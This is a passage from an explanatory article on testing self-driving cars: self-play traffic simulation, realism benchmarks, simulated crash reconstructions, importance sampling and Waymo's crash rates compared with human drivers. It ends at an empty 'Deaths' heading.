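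Now suppose the copies have learned to go first when the van is in their lane, and one of them meets a human driver. They both go and crash if the van is in the car's lane, and both wait if it is in the human's. The car averages −0.5 points with humans, even though it never fails with copies of itself. More self-play would not correct the habit, because every encounter with a copy reinforces it. A human driver would often brake in time or wave the car through, so the result would usually be milder than a crash.

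Cornelisse and colleagues point to the same problem in games that require cooperation, such as the card game Hanabi, where programs trained by self-play developed conventions that worked badly with human partners. In driving, a reward for arriving safely does not rule out reversing the whole way or using the wrong side of the road. Designers can add penalties only for the unwanted habits they anticipate.

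### How researchers score realism

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores how closely simulated road users resemble real ones. A simulator receives a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic, then generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. The scoring program uses those versions to estimate how probable the real outcome was. If a real driver slowed to 5 metres a second and about half the simulated versions did too, the simulator gets roughly half the possible credit for speed.

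The program repeats this for nine features in three groups. Movement covers speed, acceleration and turning. Interaction covers collisions, the distance to other road users and the time left before a collision. The map group covers the distance to the edge of the road and whether anyone leaves it. Under the 2024 rules, the total for vehicles is

realism = 0.20 × movement + 0.45 × interaction + 0.35 × map

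In practice, the scale's useful range is narrower than 0 to 1. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that random movement scored 0.41 under these rules and the recorded traffic scored 0.80. Under the older 2023 rules, a simulator in which nobody moved scored 0.50, probably because many scenes are full of parked cars and people waiting.

Wu and colleagues compared several simulators on recorded scenes from the 2024 challenge. SMART is a model trained to imitate recorded traffic, and CAT-K is a version of SMART trained further in closed-loop simulation.

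| Simulated vehicles | Human driving used in training | Realism | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | Recordings to imitate | 0.766 | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| *SPACeR* | An imitation model as a guide | 0.741 | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | None | 0.740 | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| SMART | Recordings to imitate | 0.720 | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| Human-regularised self-play (2024 method) | A simpler imitation model as a guide | 0.716 | 4.4% | 5.3% |
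| Plain self-play | Starting positions and destinations only | 0.710 | 3.8% | 5.3% |

CAT-K had the highest realism score, but its vehicles collided ten times as often as those of Wu and colleagues. The score measures resemblance to the recording across many features, so a model can score well despite implausible collisions if its vehicles' speeds and turns are lifelike.

Scoring simulators by how closely they match recorded driving can penalise sensible driving. In one scene from *SPACeR*, the recorded car turned into a car park, while the simulated car continued straight ahead without touching the kerb and received a low map score, although its choice was valid. Sensor errors sometimes make recorded cars appear to collide, and in those scenes a simulator scores better if it repeats the false collision.

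Rare behaviour barely affects the score. Suppose one driver in 1,000 fails to brake in a certain kind of scene. A simulator with no such drivers misses the outcome in one scene in 1,000, which lowers its average score by at most 0.001, the difference between the second and third simulators in the table. Even a simulator with the right proportion of inattentive drivers, producing 32 versions of each scene, would include one in only about 3% of scenes. Yet those drivers matter most when engineers want to know whether a driving system can avoid a crash.

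### BehaviorBench

Researchers can test a driving planner more directly by changing the traffic around it. Distelzweig and colleagues did this in May 2026 with BehaviorBench. They considered the usual tests too easy because a rule-based planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions scores 92 out of 100 on a standard nuPlan test. They therefore ranked Waymo's recorded scenes by how much interaction each required, using measures such as the number of paths that crossed the car's own, and kept the top 1,000.

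A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its destination. Otherwise, its score depends on comfort and how well it keeps to its lane. The researchers trained one planner by self-play, then tested it and the rule-based planner among several kinds of traffic.

| Surrounding traffic | Self-play planner | Rule-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers trained by the same self-play | 59.5 | 29.1 |
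| SMART, the imitation model | 48.5 | 30.4 |
| Cars that follow simple rules | 46.7 | 24.0 |
| Replayed human traffic | 38.8 | 20.6 |

The self-play planner scored about 35% lower among replayed human drivers than among its own kind of traffic. Most of that drop may come from how replay works rather than from unfamiliar driving habits. Replayed cars cannot react, and any collision, whoever caused it, ends the scene before the planner reaches its destination. The rule-based planner lost 29% even though it had never practised with any traffic.

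The collisions that the self-play planner itself caused are better evidence. Among other self-play cars, it caused close to none throughout training. Among cars that follow simple rules, which do react, its collision rate was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily over 100 billion training steps, or roughly 300 years of driving. A more complex reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, widened the gap. This planner had learned to avoid the cars it trained with rather than other cars in general.

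The result applies to self-play with one fixed set of rewards. Distelzweig and colleagues describe GigaFlow's randomly varied rewards as a highly effective way to reduce the problem, but this approach needs a large amount of practice, and choosing how widely to vary the rewards takes work. BehaviorBench also leaves out traffic lights and stop signs, which help real drivers settle who goes first.

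By varying the rewards, the researchers trained a single network to produce aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. In traffic made up of rule-based cars, the aggressive driver collided most often, but the cautious one collided slightly more often than the normal one. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can lead to dangerous encounters. Designers therefore can't prepare a car for unfamiliar driving conventions simply by making it more cautious.

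They had more success with a hybrid that used the rule-based planner for routine driving and switched to the self-play planner only when the rules offered no safe way forward. The hybrid scored 48.5 among rule-based cars and 41.7 among replayed humans, a little better than the self-play planner alone.

### A pinch of human data

Another remedy is to teach the planner the conventions people use. Human-regularised self-play does this by penalising departures from a model of human driving. A similar penalty kept Wang and colleagues' planner close to its Boston driving behaviour. In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues published a test of how little human driving data the method needs.

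They first trained a small network to imitate recorded human drivers. For any situation, it gives a probability τ(a) for each possible action a. They then froze this network and trained a planner, with probabilities π(a), to reduce

self-play loss + 0.075 × average of Σ τ(a) ln(τ(a) / π(a))

The sum is zero when the planner's probabilities match the imitation network's, and it grows as they diverge. At the narrow gap, suppose the imitation network waits 90% of the time when the van blocks its lane. A planner that waits only 10% of the time has a sum of 1.76, which adds 0.13 to its loss. One that waits 99% of the time adds only 0.01. Although the penalty is small, it can determine which convention the planner learns, because the two earn equal rewards. This would explain why a little human data could have a large effect. The planner learns to avoid crashes through practice, so the recordings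 are needed only to show which of several workable habits people prefer.

Two of the researchers had tried the idea in 2024 with a much slower simulator, which limited them to 140 million steps of practice. The new planner trained for 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, and used 30 minutes of human driving data. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics chip. The planner caused a collision in 0.7% of 10,000 random scenes with replayed traffic, compared with 2.1% for the same planner without human data and 1.6% for CAT-K, which used 52 days of human driving.

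The collisions also became milder with human data. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, a level at which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The planner without human data had learned to hurry because points earned later were worth less, and it finished its scenes in 3.8 seconds on average. The planner with human data took 6.4 seconds, kept longer gaps and gave way more readily at junctions.

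However, the planner with 30 minutes of human data left the road in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6% without that data. The human data made the planner better at dealing with other road users, but the share of scenes it completed without colliding or leaving the road hardly changed, at 96.8% and 96.7%.

Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the planners in the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths. They varied the number of maps used in self-play, each with its own road layout and starting positions. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planner caused a collision.

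| Training maps | Rule-based traffic: no human data | Rule-based traffic: 30 minutes | Replayed traffic: no human data | Replayed traffic: 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.9% | 16.8% | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 4.4% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | 2.8% | 4.9% | 2.6% |

More maps helped far more than human data did, up to a point. Without human data, the collision rate levelled off between 10,000 and 50,000 maps, as the rise from 3.2% to 3.8% is within the margin of error. Human data made the clearest difference among replayed humans, cutting the collision rate almost by half at 50,000 maps. Among rule-based cars, it didn't help at 10,000 maps and helped modestly at 50,000. This fits the idea that the recordings teach human habits rather than general skill.

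Conversely, planners trained only against recorded humans did worse in traffic that responded to them, which their training had not included. They caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with replayed traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% when copies of the planner controlled all road users.

Thirty minutes of driving is also too short to contain much rare behaviour. The recordings came from expert drivers driving Waymo's cars, so they are a particularly poor source of drunk or distracted driving. Other people in the recordings were reacting to a car with a human driver. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars reliably stop for them and step out more often, older recordings will not show the change. Cornelisse and colleagues relied on replayed and rule-based traffic, and they leave open how far their results would apply to real roads.

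### A stronger guide

*SPACeR* (2025) replaces the small imitation network with CAT-K, a model trained on Waymo's full training set. During self-play, CAT-K takes the whole scene as input and rates every action of every vehicle, so the learner gets guidance at each step rather than only when it crashes or arrives. This method's realism score was 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.716 for the 2024 version of human-regularised self-play.

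Even when the guide was a much smaller imitation model that scored only 0.636, the trained vehicles reached 0.732. They outperformed their guide because they also learned from the consequences of their own actions. The finished network is about a fiftieth the size of CAT-K and simulates 212 scenes a second on one chip, compared with 22.5 for the larger kind of model.

Speed matters because the main purpose of these simulated drivers is to test planners. *SPACeR* used them to score 38 planners and compared the scores with those from log replay. The scores agreed less with log replay than those obtained with CAT-K traffic did, which *SPACeR* interprets as a sign that its vehicles react more realistically. This is plausible because log replay produces false crashes, but traffic that behaved unrealistically would also lower the agreement. Only a comparison with the planners' results on real roads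 could show which simulator ranks them correctly.

### Pedestrians and cyclists

Pedestrians and cyclists are harder to imitate than cars because they are less bound to lanes and change direction more freely. In *SPACeR*, plain self-play scored 0.648 for their realism, and guidance from an imitation model raised this to 0.729. However, the challenge's measures suit them poorly, because none checks whether a pedestrian keeps to the pavement or uses a crossing.

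*SHRED*, an October 2026 report by researchers at Applied Intuition and the University of California, Berkeley, describes self-play in which cars, pedestrians and cyclists learn together without human demonstrations. Each type has its own rewards and its own way of moving. Pedestrians lose points for standing in the road away from a crossing, but the penalty is mild enough that they sometimes jaywalk. Cyclists earn points for riding near the edge of the road. A car loses twice as many points for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting another car.

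*SHRED* reports a realism score of 0.721 for all three types together under the 2024 rules, compared with 0.717 for *SPACeR* and 0.752 for CAT-K. It reports 0.722 on the 2025 test, which uses different rules. The method uses some human data, because its designers relied on Waymo's recordings to set details such as how sharply a car can brake before it loses points for comfort.

When the researchers gave every road user the same rewards and equations of motion, the overall score fell to 0.686. The score for cars fell most, from 0.742 to 0.699. This is weak evidence that realistic pedestrians lead to more realistic cars, since the simplified version also made the cars move like pedestrians.

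A planning test isolates the effect better. The researchers trained a second planner with the same maps, car dynamics and car rewards, but with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. On 80 difficult scenes, including jaywalkers and road works, it scored 54.2, while the planner trained with all three learned types of road user scored 67.5. On a larger set of 335 scenes, the scores were closer, at 66.7 and 70.1. But a planner can score highly without learned pedestrians. One built by Wu and colleagues, who work at the same company, scored 70.9 on the 80 scenes after training with scripted pedestrians in a world that also contained road works and crashed cars.

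*SHRED* warns that self-play may not produce conventions that the rewards leave out, such as the finer rules of right of way. The researchers have not tested the planner on a real road, where a cyclist might expect it to follow these conventions.

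## Simulated crash tests and their match with the road

Simulators can also test a driving system that its makers consider ready for the road. One way is to put the system into simulated versions of crashes that human drivers had.

### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, did this for Chandler, a city in Waymo's Phoenix service area. They requested records of all 107 fatal crashes there from 2008 to 2017 and obtained them for 92. They excluded crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph and roles a Waymo car could not take, such as a motorcyclist's, which left 72 crashes with 91 drivers to replace.

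An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, the vehicles' data recorders. Its staff did not know who would run the simulations or why.

Replacing a driver with Waymo's system could change the timing enough to avoid a crash by luck. If a speeding driver had hit a car that was turning left, Waymo's system would start from the same point but arrive after the other car had gone, because it keeps to the speed limit. The test would then count the crash as avoided. Scanlon and colleagues therefore adjusted the starting point so that the two cars would collide if neither reacted. In the simulation, the other car never braked or swerved, even if its real driver had. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

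| Driver replaced by Waymo's system | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose unexpected move started the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because Waymo's system avoided these crashes by stopping at red lights, giving way and staying in its lane, without ever needing to brake or steer urgently. A computer that follows the rules and is never impaired by alcohol would be expected to avoid them.

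Responding to someone else's mistake is a harder test. In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. In the four that became less severe, someone turned left across its path. In the best of these four, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In the worst, the car hit a motorcyclist at 35 mph instead of 43, and the risk fell only from 48% to 37%. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) stated that the system had "completely avoided or mitigated 100% of crashes" except those in which it was struck from behind. That is accurate, but the 100% includes the collision with the motorcyclist.

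The study's main weakness is that it includes only situations in which human drivers failed. A system could avoid all 72 crashes, cause 100 new ones, perhaps by misreading junctions that people handle easily, and still get a perfect score. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that a driving system may fail in different ways from a human. They also warn that judging a system by such a small set of known crashes could lead engineers to tailor its design to those crashes.

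The reconstructions were also incomplete. Police records rarely described the surrounding traffic, so most simulations left out vehicles that might have blocked the car's view or its escape route. The simulated sensors always performed at their average level, and the car narrowly avoided some junction crashes. The sample is also small. If the 52 cases in the first row were a random sample, a perfect score would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 5.6%.

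### An attentive human as the benchmark

Police had reported many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes as impaired, so doing better than they did is a low standard. Waymo therefore built a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. The model's reaction time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear:

reaction time = a + b × time the surprising event takes to unfold

Waymo fitted its model of a human driver to recordings of real drivers in crashes and near-crashes. The model reacts sooner to a child who runs into the road than to a car that slowly drifts out of its lane. No human drives as well as the model all the time, because everyone looks away from the road occasionally.

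Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared the model with Waymo's system in the 16 Chandler simulations that had required urgent braking or steering. Waymo's system prevented 12 of the crashes and the model prevented 10. The system removed 93% of the serious injury risk, compared with 84% for the model. A difference of two crashes is weak evidence that the system performs better than the model. The results date from 2022 or earlier, since a version of the paper from that year gives the same figures.

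The comparison covers only the last moments before a crash. Scanlon and colleagues explain that the model takes over at the speed and position that Waymo's system had already chosen. The comparison therefore cannot show whether an attentive human would have slowed down earlier or would have been driving too fast to stop.

Waymo uses the same benchmark before it launches a service. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 13,000 simulated scenarios for San Francisco and central Phoenix, in which another road user does something surprising. Most use sensor data from a test track. Engineers sort the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict, and in each group the system must have no more collisions or serious injuries than the model. Good results with turning cars, for example, therefore can't offset poor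 results with pedestrians.

Waymo's system passed the test. The test was strict in one respect, because Waymo simulated the model braking, swerving left and swerving right in each scenario and counted only the model's best result. However, Waymo chose the model's reaction time, which determines how hard the test is to pass.

The number of simulated collisions can also be misleading. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new version of the software had more collisions than the previous one. Kusano and colleagues found that the old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. They judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes, since the system still met the standard.

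### How importance sampling works

Waymo's scenario library is not meant to estimate a crash rate, because it does not record how often each scenario occurs on the road. Importance sampling can produce such an estimate, by drawing dangerous situations more often than they occur in ordinary traffic and giving each result a smaller weight to compensate:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

estimated crash rate = (sum of w(x) over all runs that crash) / (number of runs)

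Here p(x) is the probability of situation x in a model of ordinary traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the test.

Suppose a car ahead brakes very hard in one of every 10,000 encounters. The driving system crashes in 2% of those encounters and in none of the others, so its true crash rate is 2 per million encounters. A tester who does not know this rate runs 100,000 simulations and makes the car ahead brake that hard in half of them. Each crash then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002.

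| | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected runs with hard braking | 10 | 50,000 |
| Expected crashes | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Estimated crash rate | Usually zero | About 2 per million |

The importance-sampling estimate has a typical error of about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 500 million runs to match it. But the weight depends on the assumption that hard braking occurs once in 10,000 encounters. If it really occurs three times as often, the estimate will be a third of the true rate, and the mistake won't show up in the simulation results.

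Testers rarely know in advance which situations are dangerous, so O'Kelly and colleagues had a program search for them. It began with a traffic model trained on recordings of motorway driving and ran a batch of simulations. It then picked the runs that came closest to a collision, usually the worst 1% to 20%, and made similar situations more likely in the next batch. After several rounds, most runs simulated the more dangerous situations that the traffic model could produce.

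Such a search can find one kind of danger and miss another. Suppose a system crashes when a merging car's speed is at least four standard deviations above average or at least three below. If speeds follow a normal distribution, the probabilities are about 0.003% and 0.135%. A tester who has found only the fast cars centres the test on them and gets an estimate of about 0.003%, which is 44 times too low. Repeated tests would give similar estimates, because a dangerously slow car would turn up only once in about 780 billion runs. Arief and colleagues warn about this kind of hidden underestimate.

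Long scenes cause a different problem, because the weight of a whole scene is the product of the weights at every step and can vary enormously. Suppose each step's weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The average squared weight, which largely determines how many runs the tester needs, then grows by 25% with each step. It is about 9 after ten steps and about 5 billion after 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten steps a second. This is one reason that, as Liu and Feng note, most such tests use short scenes with few road users.

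### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues tested the car on longer drives by training the surrounding traffic to challenge it (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Nature, 2023). The simulated drivers usually behave normally, but at certain moments they make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. A neural network learns which moves are most likely to expose a weakness and when to make them. The researchers then reweight the results to estimate how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic.

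The method gets around the curse of rarity by removing uneventful stretches from the training data and joining the remaining moments together. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, gives the example of keeping the moment when another driver runs a red light. Changing only the dangerous moments also helps control the weights, because every unchanged step has a weight of 1.

Feng and colleagues report that their simulation method makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. RAND estimates that it would take 8.8 billion miles of driving to measure a human-level death rate to within 20%. If the same speedup applied, that would fall to between 88,000 and 8.8 million simulated miles.

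The researchers also tested a real car, running driving software called Autoware, on a motorway track and a city track, using augmented reality to simulate the traffic around it. This setup tests the simulator's assumptions about steering, braking and delays in the car's computer. The tests cannot show whether real drivers make dangerous moves as often as the simulated ones do, or whether the car's sensors would detect a real vehicle cutting in.

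### Comparing simulated and real results

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same test with the same software in the simulator and on a track. Waymo does this before each launch with about 70 scenarios. A test driver sits in the car but lets it hit the target if the software fails to stop it, so the targets have to be soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists. Kusano and colleagues require the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track. They also require that in most scenarios the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at any moment, which usually means it brakes no earlier.

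They report that the simulator gives a cautious estimate of the number of collisions, but do not give the size of the difference in speed, position or collision rate. A simulator could meet both conditions and still be far too pessimistic. The track tests also leave out collisions with other vehicles, although 52% of the simulated scenarios involve a possible conflict with one.

Kusano and colleagues ran the whole simulated test about ten times with the same software. The collision score usually changed by no more than 1.5% and the serious-injury score by no more than 0.6%. This shows that the simulator is consistent but not that it is accurate, since a simulator with the wrong braking distance would give equally consistent results.

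Waabi reports an average error of about 10 centimetres for every 30 metres travelled when it compares simulated drives with their real counterparts. Because these pairs start from drives on real roads, the average may not apply to emergencies like those Waymo stages on its track, when tyres and brakes are near their limits.

When a test driver takes over from the software, Waymo simulates what would have happened otherwise. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the simulation continues from the car's last position and speed and checks whether its path would have crossed anyone else's. If so, it also simulates how the other road user might have reacted. In 6.1 million miles of driving in 2019, Waymo counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, of which 29 were simulated. Nobody can check those 29 directly, because the test driver's intervention changed what happened.

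Researchers can also compare simulated crashes with real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) found that drivers in real crashes typically brake harder as the collision approaches. In two earlier programs for generating crashes, the other vehicle mostly kept accelerating into the car under test. A driving system might fail to avoid such a vehicle but avoid one driven by a human who brakes late. The paper's program, CrashSim, reproduced the braking more closely.

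### Events missing from the traffic model

Reweighting can correct for sampling known events too often, but it cannot account for events that the traffic model omits. If the model gives a mattress falling off a lorry a probability of zero, an engineer could add that scenario by hand, but its weight would be 0 / q(x) = 0, so a crash in it would add nothing to the estimated crash rate. Faster methods have the same limit because they also take their probabilities from the traffic model.

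Waymo's scenario library has no weights, but engineers still have to think of each situation or find it in their data. Kusano and colleagues checked the library against 419 simulated collisions from test drives in which the driver had taken over and someone else had caused the conflict. The library did not cover 106 of them (25%). Many of these were quite ordinary, including 46 in which vehicles left parking spaces or driveways in ways the existing scenarios had not included. Waymo had found the missing cases by driving on real roads, and it added scenarios to cover them.

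## Crash rates of driverless cars in service

Real crashes include situations that nobody thought to simulate, and counting crashes requires no model of traffic. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Its fleet there also grew, so crashes per mile would be a more useful comparison between the two years.

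### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes crash rates for its driverless miles in five areas. The latest release covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

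| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injury, with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injury, with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| An injury, with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

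The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, a standard calculation for rare events, and leave out uncertainty in the human figure, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The results have changed little since the previous release, which covered 220 million miles to March 2026 and gave reductions of 94%, 82% and 82% for the first three outcomes.

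Figures for single cities can be much less certain than they look. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

Waymo does best at junctions, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. It had two injury crashes involving no other vehicle, against 72 expected. Its weakest result is for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes against 169 expected, a reduction of 48%. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, and the average car is the one in front in half of its two-car rear-end crashes. A car that never ran into another, but was hit from behind as often as the average car, would therefore show a reduction of about 50%.

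### How Waymo makes the comparison

Operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Waymo counts its own crashes from those reports. It calculates the crash rate of human drivers from police records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then adjusts the human rate to give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts usually have more crashes per mile.

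Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers have to be compared in the same unit. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes, so its rate should be compared with the rate of human-driven vehicles in crashes. In the United States in 2022, that rate was 3.3 vehicles per million miles, while the number of crashes was 1.9 per million miles. Using the lower figure would make a driverless fleet look much worse than it is.

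NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage on those outcomes.

The result also depends on which crashes are counted. Over their first 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes (Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*). In June 2025, Waymo refocused its public page on the most severe outcomes. This is reasonable because human drivers often fail to report minor crashes, but it also makes Waymo's best figures more prominent. The company still offers the figures for minor crashes as a download.

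Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages. The data include hardly any driving in snow. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as a collision between two other cars avoiding a robotaxi that had stopped oddly. Police data treat human drivers in the same way, so the comparison is consistent, but it misses this kind of harm on both sides.

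The count of serious crashes depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a crash as unknown if it cannot obtain the report in time. With only three serious crashes counted, each additional one would lower the 95% reduction by nearly two percentage points.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied it to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. They found 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions and 92% fewer with pedestrians, according to Waymo's summary, and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Peer reviewers can check the method and the arithmetic, but they rely on Waymo's reports of its crashes and mileage.

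### Insurance claims

Waymo has also worked with Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, to compare its cars with human drivers on liability claims. Unlike the crash counts, these claims partly reflect who was responsible, because they concern damage or injury for which someone holds the insured party liable. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims.

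The second covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. *Waymo shows 90% fewer claims than advanced human-driven vehicles* (Musselwhite, 2024) reports that Waymo had nine property damage claims. An 88% reduction implies that human drivers would have had about 75. Allowing for chance in the nine claims gives a reduction of between 77% and 95%.

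Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics consider it unfair to compare new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars. They argue that the result mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Swiss Re's study helps to answer this objection, because the reductions were still 86% and 90% when it compared Waymo only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

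Emergency braking is also too limited to explain the crash figures. By Waymo's account, it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes. That would reduce the total by about an eighth, and would do little to prevent crashes at junctions, where Waymo's advantage is largest.

### Independent analyses

The most thorough independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined reports of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They read the operator's description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. After excluding some incidents, such as those on private property, they judged that 159 of the remaining 736 met or might have met that standard.

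Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver aboard, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer (95% interval 60–75%). In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than into human-driven cars, although that difference could be due to chance. This is some evidence against the complaint that Waymo's cars cause rear-end crashes by braking unexpectedly.

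Teoh and colleagues had to judge which incidents to count. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 16% of the incidents they had judged too minor to report. If the same share of Waymo's driverless incidents judged too minor should have been counted, its crash rate would still be about 44% below the human rate.

The result varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Much of the difference between the two San Francisco figures arises because the analyses used different human injury-crash rates.

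| Human drivers in injury crashes, per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Teoh and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues, divided by 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 1.87 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for almost the whole gap. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high as that of Teoh and colleagues after the correction. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is probably fairer for cars that often drive in dense traffic, but it makes the result depend heavily on how the company adjusts for location. With the benchmark in the last column, Waymo's current injury-crash rate in San Francisco would be 64%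 lower than the human rate instead of 90% lower.

Teoh and colleagues counted the crashes independently, but took the mileage from Waymo and the descriptions from the operators. Jang's preprint gives a reason to be wary of those descriptions. Jang used a language model to sort operators' reports by type of crash. The recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the operators' text. Jang therefore used the contact points instead of the text to determine which car hit the other in rear-end crashes.

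Robotaxis often travel empty, which introduces a different bias, because a human-driven car always has at least one person who could be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Jang found that someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of human ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. But cars carrying passengers may take different routes at different times than empty ones, so this adjustment is also imperfect.

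Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including people outside its car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The 82% reduction in airbag crashes is strong evidence that empty seats do not explain most of the benefit. Having fewer people at risk also benefits the public, unless robotaxis add a lot of traffic. With injury crashes at 18% of the human rate, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before total injury crashes rose.

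According to Infobae, Koopman objects that summary safety figures can serve as public relations, playing down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. This is a fair criticism of using crash rates to measure how well the cars cope, because a robotaxi can block a junction without crashing. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in a statement reported by Smart Cities Dive that people should instead judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video. Both arguments can be right, because cars with a low crash rate can still make frequent awkward stops.

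IIHS president David Harkey said that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers" (IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). He also said that the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues had to remove duplicate reports and read hundreds of descriptions by hand, which will become impractical as fleets grow.

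### Deaths

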